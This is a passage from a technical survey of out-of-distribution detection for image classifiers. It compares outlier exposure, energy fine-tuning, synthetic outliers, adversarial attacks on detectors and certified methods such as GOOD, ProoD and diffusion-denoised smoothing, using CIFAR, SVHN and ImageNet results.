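Training a CIFAR-10 network on noise greatly lowers its confidence on house numbers but does not lower it on CIFAR-100 or classroom images. This is probably because the network can separate noise from CIFAR-10 by whether an image has the texture of an ordinary photograph, which CIFAR-100 images also have. When the familiar images are house numbers, a network learns a more useful distinction from noise. Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.732 for the plain SVHN network, 0.551 for CEDA and 0.435 for ACET. The effect of training on outliers therefore depends on how the outlier set relates to the familiar images as well as on how varied it is.

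CEDA has the lowest possible confidence on random noise, but an attacker can raise it to 0.985 by altering the noise slightly, because random samples cover too little of the space around them. ACET mostly prevents this, at least against an attack similar to the one used in its training, and its test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the other two networks. But its confidence on CIFAR-100 is the same as the plain network's, so searching harder around noise images doesn't make up for the lack of photographs among the training outliers.

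### Training the energy score

Outlier exposure changes the differences between logits. Liu and colleagues instead train their overall level, using the energy score $S_E$. They fine-tune the network with the usual classification loss plus 0.1 times

$$\mathbb E_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max(0,\,a-S_E(x))^2\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\,S_E(x')-b)^2\big].$$

This penalises familiar images that score below $a$ and outliers that score above $b$. With $a=23$ and $b=5$, the earlier CIFAR-10 image with a score of 11.19 has a penalty of 139.5. The house number at 7.11 would have a penalty of 4.5 if it were a training outlier. (The paper's ranges for the two margins appear to be swapped. As printed, they would let outliers score higher than familiar images.)

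Liu and colleagues compared energy fine-tuning with outlier exposure using the same network, outliers and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over six test sets was 51.0% for plain confidence, 33.0% for the energy score without fine-tuning, 8.5% for outlier exposure and 3.3% for energy fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, it was 58.1% for outlier exposure and 47.6% for energy fine-tuning. Classification error changed by about half a percentage point or less.

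With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CelebA as the outlier sets, energy fine-tuning had AUROCs of 0.99, 0.94 and 1.00, while JEM's confidence had 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79. But JEM has to generate its own negative examples, while energy fine-tuning is given a large collection of photographs, so the gap reflects the value of those photographs more than any weakness in JEM's objective.

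GradNorm has no such comparison. Igoe and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.995 for it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the 0.986 that Liu and colleagues measured for outlier exposure, but the two studies used different networks, and plain confidence also scored differently on them.

### The quantities these methods share

Outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning and an extra outlier class look like different methods. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each would learn with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. They found that all of these methods estimate one or both of two quantities:

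- $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that an input is familiar rather than one of the training outliers.
- $p(y\mid x,i)$, the probability of each class if the input is familiar.

By Bayes' rule,

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)}{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)+p(x\mid o)\,p(o)},$$

where $o$ stands for the training outliers. A discriminator like ProoD's can learn this from examples of each kind.

For outlier exposure, consider everything the loss contributes at one input $x$. With probability $p(i\mid x)$ the input is familiar and the target is its label, and otherwise the target is the uniform distribution. If $\lambda$ equals the ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, the best prediction is the weighted average of these targets:

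$$\hat p(y\mid x)=p(i\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,i)+\frac1K\bigl(1-p(i\mid x)\bigr).$$

CCU and ProoD build this formula into their architectures, while outlier exposure only learns it from examples. Where neither in-distribution images nor outliers occur in training, $p(i\mid x)$ is undefined and the loss imposes no constraint, so the classifier can become confident again far from the data.

Energy fine-tuning has a similarly simple solution. Minimising the weighted sum of its two squared penalties gives

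$$S_E(x)=b+(a-b)\,p(i\mid x).$$

The energy score thus becomes a rescaled discriminator. The class probabilities are still those of an ordinary classifier, so this solution does not help a system that uses confidence instead of the energy score.

Together, the methods use three scores:

$$s_1=p(i\mid x),\qquad s_2=p(i\mid x)\max_y p(y\mid x,i),$$
$$s_3=p(i\mid x)\Big[\max_y p(y\mid x,i)-\frac1K\Big]+\frac1K .$$

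Energy fine-tuning gives the score $s_1$, and outlier exposure gives $s_3$. A classifier with an extra outlier class can use either $s_1$, one minus that class's probability, or $s_2$, the highest probability among the original classes.

The three scores can rank pictures differently. Suppose a clear picture has $p(i\mid x)=0.6$ and a top class probability of 0.95, and a blurry one has 0.9 and 0.5. With ten classes, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.61 for the clear picture and 0.90, 0.45 and 0.46 for the blurry one, so only $s_1$ ranks the blurry picture as more familiar. With two classes, the blurry picture's $s_3$ is 0.5, the lowest possible value, although the picture is probably familiar.

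Density models fit the same scheme, because a perfect density model ranks inputs in the same order as a perfect discriminator between images from the training distribution and uniform noise. This also helps explain the limits of CEDA, which uses smoother noise as its outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then tested the methods with one type of network. They trained mainly on outliers from OpenImages, a collection of photographs, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive content. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10. The methods in the last two rows use a discriminator that shares all but its final layer with a classifier.

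| | Average of 7 outlier sets | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure ($s_3$) | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| Energy fine-tuning ($s_1$) | 18.6% | 10.4% | 65.6% |
| Extra class, $s_1$ | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Extra class, $s_2$ | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| Discriminator alone, $s_1$ | 19.6% | 4.7% | 77.5% |
| Discriminator and classifier, $s_2$ | 16.0% | 8.6% | 58.8% |

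Over five combinations of familiar sets and training outliers, outlier exposure, the extra class and the shared discriminator had similar averages, as the theory predicts. They ranged from 18.3% to 19.7%, against 60.8% for plain confidence. Energy fine-tuning no longer leads, although Bitterwolf and colleagues ran it for ten epochs and trained outlier exposure from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training from the start can work better than fine-tuning.

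Most of the benefit disappears on CIFAR-100, where outlier exposure improves on plain confidence by only six points and every $s_1$ score is worse than plain confidence. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 84.6%, compared with 80.6% for the plain network. Liu and colleagues got their AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-100 by training on the web pictures, so the shared source probably accounts for part of that result.

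### Making outliers from the training data

Synthetic outliers remove the need to find a suitable set of real ones, and recent methods try to generate them near the edge of the familiar data. VOS samples unlikely points from a model of the network's features, and Dream-OOD creates outlier pictures with an image generator. *BOOD* pushes features across the nearest decision boundary by gradient ascent, then turns them into pictures with a diffusion model. But Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that synthetic outliers often lie too far from the familiar data to teach subtle distinctions.

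VOS and Dream-OOD both train the energy score, which depends only on the logits and can therefore miss some outliers. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that two inputs with different features can have identical logits. If a linear layer computes 100 logits from 512 features, the features can change in at least 412 independent directions without affecting any logit. An outlier whose features differ from those of a familiar image only in these directions gets the same energy score as that image.

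Their remedy is an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features, along with penalties that make the logits respond more strongly in the directions they are least sensitive to. Adding both to Dream-OOD lowered the average FPR95 from 40.0% to 35.9% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

However, the extra layer can't remove the blind spots. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so at least 412 directions in the original 512 features still have no effect on the 100 logits; the new layer only discards them earlier. The improvement more likely comes from changes in what the network learns, or from generating outliers in a smaller space.

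ASCOOD, from Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes outliers by altering training images with their own input gradients. For an image $x$ of class $c$, the outlier is

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A large enough $\alpha$ spoils the object's appearance but leaves most of the background intact. It also tends to raise the logit of the correct class, which makes $x'$ a difficult outlier. The network then learns to give $x'$ uniform probabilities. ACET also searches for confidently classified outliers, but it starts from noise, so its outliers have no realistic background.

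The background matters when it predicts the class. In the Waterbirds set, waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so a classifier may confidently label an empty lake as a waterbird. Using confidence alone to detect such outliers gives an AUROC of only 0.772. Regmi reports that ASCOOD lowered FPR95 by about 59% relative to the best of more than 30 other methods, which included outlier exposure with pictures of cars. On fine-grained aircraft classes, where the outliers are other aircraft, it led by about three AUROC points.

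The method relies on the network to identify the object, which the network can't do well early in training, so some "outliers" may still be good pictures of their class. Regmi therefore keeps the classification loss dominant and standardises the features, which caps confidence as layer normalisation does.

Another option is to train on unlabelled data from wherever the system operates, but this "wild" data also includes familiar images. *C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the likely outliers and updates these weights during training.

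### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and training can't fix a basic mismatch between what detection methods measure and what they are meant to detect. A classifier can learn to separate cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog. Its confidence indicates which familiar label fits best, and distances between its features indicate whether those features are unusual, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

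Their simplest example is a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but Mahalanobis distance on its features had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Familiar images can also be mistaken for outliers. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the familiar images, AUROCs for distinguishing them from outliers in new classes were about 0.6.

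To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and outliers. Even with features from a very large pretrained network, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult ImageNet outlier set was more than five points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better.

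They make three objections to outlier exposure. The trained network can still answer only with the familiar classes. The method's success depends on the training outliers, and in their experiment it did not improve detection of MNIST digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on changed versions of the familiar classes, such as blurred CIFAR-10 images and pictures of the same objects from other collections.

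The loss of accuracy is serious, because a system may need to recognise a blurry truck rather than reject it. But the evidence comes from one type of network and one outlier set, TIN-597. That set consists of ImageNet pictures, and some photographs in the other collections also come from ImageNet, so the network may partly have learned to treat ImageNet's style as a sign of an outlier. This can't explain the results for blurred and similarly altered images. Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.06% with outlier exposure and 95.16% without.

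Li and colleagues accept that adding an outlier class is the most natural way to address the mismatch, but argue that it works only when the training outliers resemble those at test time. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. This is a harsh test because it used only two outlier classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that ten were too few for the best results.

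The 2022 analysis by Bitterwolf and colleagues provides the best reply to the broader argument. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and outlier exposure does this when the different distribution is that of the training outliers. A network whose only outputs are the familiar classes can still indicate that an input is unfamiliar by moving all their probabilities towards $1/K$. The objection still applies to classifiers that have never seen outliers, and partly to $s_3$, which gives low scores to ambiguous familiar images.

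A discriminator that estimates $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that an input $x$ is an inlier, does not always detect outliers best on its own, even though this is supposedly the right quantity to estimate. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, the discriminator alone accepted 77.5% of the outliers, and combining it with the classifier's uncertainty about the label reduced this to 58.8%. When test outliers differ from the training outliers, the estimate of $p(i\mid x)$ can be badly wrong, but uncertainty about the label may still catch them.

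Whether it is a mistake to reject an ambiguous familiar image depends on the detector's purpose. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky distinguish detecting new classes from detecting failures, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues for judging a safety monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. By that standard, it is reasonable to reject a photograph whose label the classifier can't determine. The monitor should also reject a photograph of a dog that the classifier confidently labels a cat, and in that case Li and colleagues' criticism holds for either purpose.

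## Attacks and certificates

A detector can do well on a benchmark and then accept the same outliers after someone changes their pixels very slightly. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* gives an example with a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by outlier exposure. The classifier correctly had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, but it became overconfident after the experimenters made a hardly visible change of at most 0.01 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

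A benchmark tests each outlier at a single point, so it misses nearby inputs where the classifier becomes confident. These exist because tiny changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose the gap between two logits changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in any of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that widens the gap adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 3,072, or 15.4, which takes a two-class classifier from undecided to 99.99998% confident. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and the gap typically moves by only 0.28, so adding random noise to test images will almost never reveal the problem. An attack finds it by searching for the worst change, usually by following the gradient of the detector's score.

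*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to fool a detector. An attacker can alter a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier calls it a stop sign, or alter a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it. Most research covers only the first kind of attack, in which the altered image is an outlier. Meinke and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that some altered familiar images really are atypical and that robustness on familiar images usually reduces accuracy.

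Both of these attacks target the detector. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from attacks on the classifier, which alter a familiar image to get a wrong label. Outlier detectors give little protection against attacks on the classifier, so a system can't rely on them to catch labels that an attacker has changed. When Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to fool the classifier, nine detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of them, at thresholds that reject 5% of unaltered images. Chen and colleagues think detectors should accept these images, since an altered picture of a truck is still a picture of a truck.

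### Bounds from above and below

The worst-case AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image $x$ scores higher than the worst allowed version of a random outlier $z$:

$$\Pr\Big[S(x)>\max_{\lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}S(z')\Big].$$

Here $\lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on it. For a large network, nobody can compute the maximum score exactly. An attack finds an altered outlier with a high score, but a better attack might find one with a higher score. The AUROC after an attack, called the adversarial AUROC, is therefore an upper bound on the AUROC at the true maximum scores. A certificate proves that no allowed change can raise the score above some value, though the true maximum may be lower. The AUROC calculated from these proven values, called the guaranteed AUROC, is therefore a lower bound.

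Papers on attacks usually give AUROC in percent. The earlier example had ten familiar images with a confidence of 0.99, nine with 0.90 and one with 0.50, and its five outliers gave an AUROC of 78%. Suppose an attack raises the outliers to 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.80. The images at 0.99 have higher confidence than all five outliers, which gives 50 correctly ordered pairs, and those at 0.90 have higher confidence than two outliers each, which gives 18 more. The adversarial AUROC is 68%, because 68 of the 100 pairs are correctly ordered. If a certificate proves that the same outliers can't exceed 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.92, only the 50 pairs with the 0.99 images are guaranteed to stay correctly ordered, so the guaranteed AUROC is 50%. The worst-case AUROC is between 50% and 68%.

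If a method has no certificate, the only proven upper limit on its confidence is 1, so its guaranteed AUROC is 0. This zero reflects the lack of a proof and doesn't show that the detector fails. An adversarial AUROC near zero does show failure, because the attack has found images that fool the detector. A worst-case AUROC of 50% isn't equivalent to guessing, because it compares unaltered familiar images with outliers that are each given their worst-case score.

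A detector can also look robust only because the attack was poor. Training on outliers tends to flatten the score around them. Where the gradient is exactly zero, an attack that follows it has no direction to move in, even if a confident region is close by.

This seems to have happened with ATOM, a method from the same group as Chen and colleagues that trains on altered outliers and picks informative ones from a large pool. The group reported near-perfect AUROCs under changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel value. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published CIFAR-10 network with several methods and many starting points, allowing changes of only 0.01. The AUROC on SVHN fell from 99.6% to 8.6%. The AUROC of the published ACET network for CIFAR-100 also fell, from 90.2% to 0.0%, although the ACET network for CIFAR-10 stayed at 87.6%.

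### Published detectors under attack

Very small changes to an image are enough to defeat the common detectors. Chen and colleagues changed pixel values by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and averaged the results over six outlier sets. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 91.6% to 10.3% for plain confidence, from 88.5% to 32.5% for Mahalanobis distance and from 98.5% to 25.1% for outlier exposure. The AUROC of outlier exposure fell much less for a traffic-sign classifier, from 99.9% to 96.1%.

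Chen and colleagues attacked both familiar images and outliers, which makes these results look worse than those from tests that alter only one of the two. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) describes altering only one as the more reasonable test in practice. The comparison within the study is still informative. Chen and colleagues' own method, ALOE, trains on altered versions of both familiar images and outliers, and it reached 91.3% under attack.

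ODIN, which uses the gradient with respect to the input, fell from 93.9% to 28.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.6% to 21.0% on CIFAR-100. The attack as described raises the classifier's ordinary confidence rather than ODIN's adjusted score, so an attack aimed at ODIN might do more damage. No one seems to have published a test of GradNorm against an attack on the detector. GradNorm's formula gives no reason to expect resistance, because one of its two factors rises whenever the output moves away from uniform, and an attack that raises confidence moves the output that way.

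A detector can also use small changes to an image to help identify outliers. PRO, from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), searches near each test image for the lowest score and uses that as its result. This relies on the observation that scores of familiar images are more stable than those of outliers. ODIN instead takes a step that raises the score, so for small steps it adds a multiple of the gradient's length, while PRO subtracts one. Both methods can work only because they start from different scores or networks. PRO's search is not a certificate, because it doesn't limit how high an attacker could have pushed the score before PRO received the image.

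JEM might have been expected to do better, since its training looks for high-scoring images and lowers their scores. Augustin, Meinke and Hein tested its confidence on CIFAR-10 against six outlier sets in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020). They limited the total length of the change to each image (the square root of the summed squares) to 1.0, or 0.018 per value if spread evenly. Their own method, RATIO, trains on altered familiar images and altered outliers.

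| | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered outliers | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| JEM | 92.8% | 75.0% | 14.6% |
| Training on altered familiar images | 90.8% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Under attack, JEM loses nearly all its ability to detect outliers, and its AUROC on SVHN falls from 89.3% to 7.3%. Its labels are more robust. After changes of length 0.5 to the familiar images, it still classified 40.5% correctly, while the plain network got none right. Augustin and colleagues could not confirm Grathwohl and colleagues' claim that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images. On unaltered uniform noise, they measured an AUROC of 11.8%, lower than the 41% in the original paper. These results are based on JEM's confidence, so they don't show how its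 density or approximate mass would perform.

The energy score by itself is no safer against attack. When Meinke and colleagues attacked the energy-fine-tuned network that Liu and colleagues published, its AUROC on SVHN fell from 99.3% to 0.0%.

### Interval bound propagation

To prove something about every allowed change, a certificate has to cover a whole box of inputs at once. Interval bound propagation does this by passing a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of a single value. If $\underline x$ and $\overline x$ are the limits on a layer's inputs, the limits on its outputs are

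$$\overline z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\overline x+W_-\underline x+b\big),\qquad \underline z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\underline x+W_-\overline x+b\big),$$

where $W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. A positive weight makes the output largest when its input is largest, and a negative weight makes it largest when its input is smallest.

Take two inputs, 0.5 and 0.2, that may each change by 0.1. The first then lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. A layer has two units:

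$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

The upper limit for $h_1$ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the lower limit is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The upper and lower limits for $h_2$ are 0.9 and 0.5. All four limits are exact, because each is attained at some input in the box.

Let the network's output be $g=h_2-h_1$. Its calculated upper limit is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its calculated lower limit is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But $g$ equals $2x_2$, so its true range is from 0.2 to 0.6. The calculated range is twice as wide because the method treats the two units as independent. $g$ could reach 0.8 only if $x_1$ were 0.6 in $h_2$ and 0.4 in $h_1$. If $g$ is the logit of a discriminator, the certified upper limit on the probability of being familiar is 0.690, while the true maximum is 0.646.

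The error is safe because it only makes the calculated range too wide, but it compounds with depth. If every layer took the sum and the difference of two values, with constants large enough to keep all units active, the range would be 4 times too wide after five layers and 32 times too wide after ten. An ordinary image classifier has more than ten layers and was never trained to keep the bounds tight, so interval bound propagation usually proves nothing useful about it. The bounds can be tight if training includes them, because the network can then learn weights that add little error.

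### GOOD: certifying the classifier itself

GOOD, short for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection, trains a classifier to have low certified confidence around outliers. For each pair of classes, it calculates an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$ anywhere in the box. The confidence then satisfies

$$\text{confidence}\le\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_{l}e^{-u_{kl}}},\qquad u_{kk}=0.$$

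With ten classes and a limit of 1 on every difference, confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9 × 0.368), or 0.232. For the chimpanzee, GOOD proves that confidence stays below 22.7% under any change within the limit of 0.01.

Early in training the limits are enormous, and minimising this expression directly causes numerical trouble. GOOD instead takes the largest of them, $u$, and adds the following to the usual classification loss for each training outlier:

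$$\log\Big(\frac{u^2}{2}+1\Big).$$

A limit of 1,000 contributes only 13.1, so it doesn't dominate the classification loss. Near zero, the expression behaves like $u^2/2$, so training keeps reducing the last small differences. The box size and the outlier loss weight also start at zero and grow gradually.

Some training outliers look so much like familiar images that a network can give them a low certified confidence only by becoming unsure of the familiar images too. For example, the 80 Million Tiny Images collection still contained pictures from CIFAR-10's classes after filtering. GOOD therefore has a version that certifies only the easiest share of each batch, 80% in GOOD80, and trains for low confidence on the rest using only the unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, GOOD80 had an AUROC of 85.6% on unaltered pictures and a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%. GOOD100,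 which certifies every training outlier, had 70.0% and 54.2%.

The guarantees are much stronger when the outliers are easy to tell apart from the familiar images. A GOOD100 classifier for SVHN had an accuracy of 96.3% and guaranteed AUROCs of 97.3% on CIFAR-100 and 98.1% on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 0.03. On handwritten letters, a digit classifier trained without letters reached an AUROC of 99.0% with a mean confidence of 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure. But its guaranteed AUROC on letters was only 3.3% for changes of up to 0.3. The best attack lowered the AUROC to 53.8%, so the true worst case is somewhere between 3.3% and 53.8%.

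GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1%, the same as a plain network of the same design. But GOOD needs a fairly shallow network because its bounds loosen with depth, and a standard deeper network reaches about 95%. That gap of about five percentage points should be counted as accuracy lost to certification. GOOD's network is also large, at 135 megabytes.

### ProoD: certifying a small network beside the classifier

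ProoD avoids this cost by certifying only its discriminator, the small network that estimates the probability $\hat p(i\mid x)$ that an input is familiar. The classifier beside it can be any network. ProoD averages the classifier's output with $1/K$, giving the classifier's output the weight $\hat p(i\mid x)$. In the worst case, an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, so its output for one class is 1. This gives

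$$\text{confidence}\le\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\hat p_{\max},$$

where $\hat p_{\max}$ is the certified upper limit on $\hat p(i\mid x)$ over the box. With ten classes and a limit of 0.2, confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28, whatever the attacker does to the classifier.

The discriminator learns by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{\text{familiar }x}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x)}\big)+\mathbb E_{\text{outlier }z}\log\big(1+e^{\overline g(z)}\big),$$

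where $g$ is its logit and $\overline g(z)$ is the upper limit from interval bound propagation. Only the outliers get a box. There is just one limit to calculate for each outlier, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes, or 10,000 in total for a hundred classes. Five layers are enough. Meinke and colleagues also tried ten designs of up to eight layers and found no link between size and the strength of the guarantee.

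Such a small network detects ordinary outliers poorly. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the discriminator alone had an AUROC of 72.6%, with 65.6% guaranteed. ProoD therefore trains its classifier by outlier exposure, using the combined output in the loss and keeping the discriminator fixed. The classifier detects unaltered outliers, and the discriminator limits the damage when an attack defeats the classifier.

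The discriminator's training treats familiar images and outliers as equally common, so it underestimates the probability that an image is familiar. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to its logit. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds of being familiar by about 20, equivalent to assuming one outlier for every twenty familiar images. This helps on ordinary images but greatly weakens the guarantee. A certified limit of 0.2 on the probability of being familiar rises to 0.83, and the limit on the classifier's confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

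The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers and changes of up to 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained the earlier methods with the same training outliers, taken from OpenImages.

| | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUROC | Adversarial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 94.4% | 0% | 24.1% |
| ACET | 93.43% | 99.3% | 0% | 4.6% |
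| GOOD80 | 87.39% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 76.8% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 54.1% |

ProoD matches outlier exposure on accuracy and on detecting unaltered outliers, and it adds a guarantee that outlier exposure lacks. Its proven lower bound of 53.3% is higher than ATOM's and ACET's results under actual attacks. ProoD's worst case lies between 53.3% and 54.1%, while GOOD80's could be anywhere from 43.4% to 76.8%. GOOD80 may well be the more robust detector on SVHN, but its accuracy is more than seven points lower.

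On CIFAR-100, ProoD's guarantee is weak. With SVHN as the outliers, its AUROC was 91.5% on unaltered pictures, but its guaranteed AUROC was 19.7%. The attack lowered the AUROC to 19.8%, so a better proof could raise the guarantee by at most 0.1 points. The added constant probably explains much of this weakness. For CIFAR-100 it is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148, and the discriminator alone had a guaranteed AUROC of 58.2%. ATOM had an AUROC of 67.0% after the attack, but it has no guarantee, and its accuracy was 68.3%, against 77.2% for ProoD. GOOD has no CIFAR-100 result because attempts to train it there failed.

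The results are better on Restricted ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal. ProoD's accuracy was 97.25%, compared with 97.10% for outlier exposure. Its guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% on flowers, 67.4% on aircraft and 65.7% on cars, and its AUROC on the unaltered pictures was at least 96.9%. Adding the discriminator to an existing classifier trained by outlier exposure, without retraining the classifier, gives a guaranteed AUROC of 50.1% on flowers instead of 57.5%.

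### How much the guarantee covers

The most serious limit is that a system would have to reject a large share of its familiar inputs to benefit from the guarantee. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD wrongly accepted 9.1% of unaltered SVHN house numbers (its FPR95), compared with 15.4% for outlier exposure. Under attack, it accepted all of them. This is compatible with an AUROC of 54%, because the altered outliers score below about the more confident half of the CIFAR-10 images, while the threshold has to be near the scores of the least confident ones.

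None of the other methods does much better on this measure. GOOD80's FPR95 under attack was 48.8%, but its certified upper bound was 100%. ProoD's discriminator alone is guaranteed an FPR95 of at most 84.9%, which is too weak to be useful. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot give useful guarantees at a fixed threshold.

The proof also covers only small changes. A limit of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, while much of the work on attacks uses 8/255, about three times as much. At that larger limit, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 46.1% to 39.2%, a smaller drop than one might expect. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

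A certificate also applies to particular outliers. It proves that the classifier's confidence on a given image of a house number stays below some bound when the image is altered, but whether the next image will have an equally good certificate is a statistical question. ProoD's guarantees carried over from OpenImages to test collections it had not seen, but they depend on a suitable set of training outliers and do not cover altered familiar images.

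CCU, the earlier method with two density models, has a narrow certificate. Its proofs cover balls around noise images, but under the changes that GOOD and ProoD cover, its guaranteed AUROC was 0% on every outlier set in GOOD's tests.

### Certified detection after ProoD

Randomised smoothing can also provide a certificate, and it works for networks too deep for interval bounds. It replaces a classifier with its average prediction over many noisy copies of the input. Moving the input a little barely changes which noisy copies are likely, so the average can't change abruptly. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, each averaged probability changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

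Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply this to outliers. Let $p$ be the highest averaged probability at an input, and suppose it is more than 0.5. Their theorem says that within a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, confidence is at most

$$p+\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.12$ and $p=0.6$, confidence stays below 0.80 within a distance of 0.03. For $p$ above about 0.66, the limit exceeds 1 and says nothing.

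The theorem gives no bound for inputs whose averaged confidence is below 0.5, which includes the outliers that a good detector recognizes. Franco and colleagues assign those inputs a score of 0, the best possible result for an outlier, although they have proved nothing about them. They also replace the scores of familiar images with upper limits, which can only raise them. The "guaranteed" AUROC of 89.0% that they report for small distances is therefore not a lower bound on the worst case. As they note, it isn't directly comparable with ProoD's 53.3%.

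The rule about the rate of change holds for every input, so a sound version seems possible. An outlier with an averaged confidence of 0.1 can't exceed 0.43 within a distance of 0.05. But changing every value of a CIFAR image by 0.01 moves it a distance of 0.55, where the rule gives no useful limit. Smoothing is also slow, because Franco and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Even then, the result holds only with a stated probability, which is 99.9% in their tests.

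The full method, DISTRO, puts a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier. The diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes the noise in a single step, which should also remove an attacker's changes. ProoD's discriminator is unchanged. Averaged over the outlier sets for CIFAR-10, the AUROC under attack rose from 64.2% to 83.2%, and accuracy stayed at 95.5%. DISTRO also classified 73% of familiar images correctly under changes of 2/255, compared with 3% for ProoD.

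The guaranteed AUROC for changes of up to 0.01 did not improve (59.5% against 59.6%) because it comes from the discriminator. The gain under attack is therefore empirical, and Franco and colleagues point out that the random noise makes standard attacks much less effective. A stronger attack might reduce the gain. When they retrained all the methods on the same type of network, the gain was smaller, from 64.6% to 71.7%. Those results also include an impossible entry for ATOM, whose guaranteed AUROC of 97.6%, a lower bound, is higher than its adversarial AUROC of 62.8%, an upper bound.

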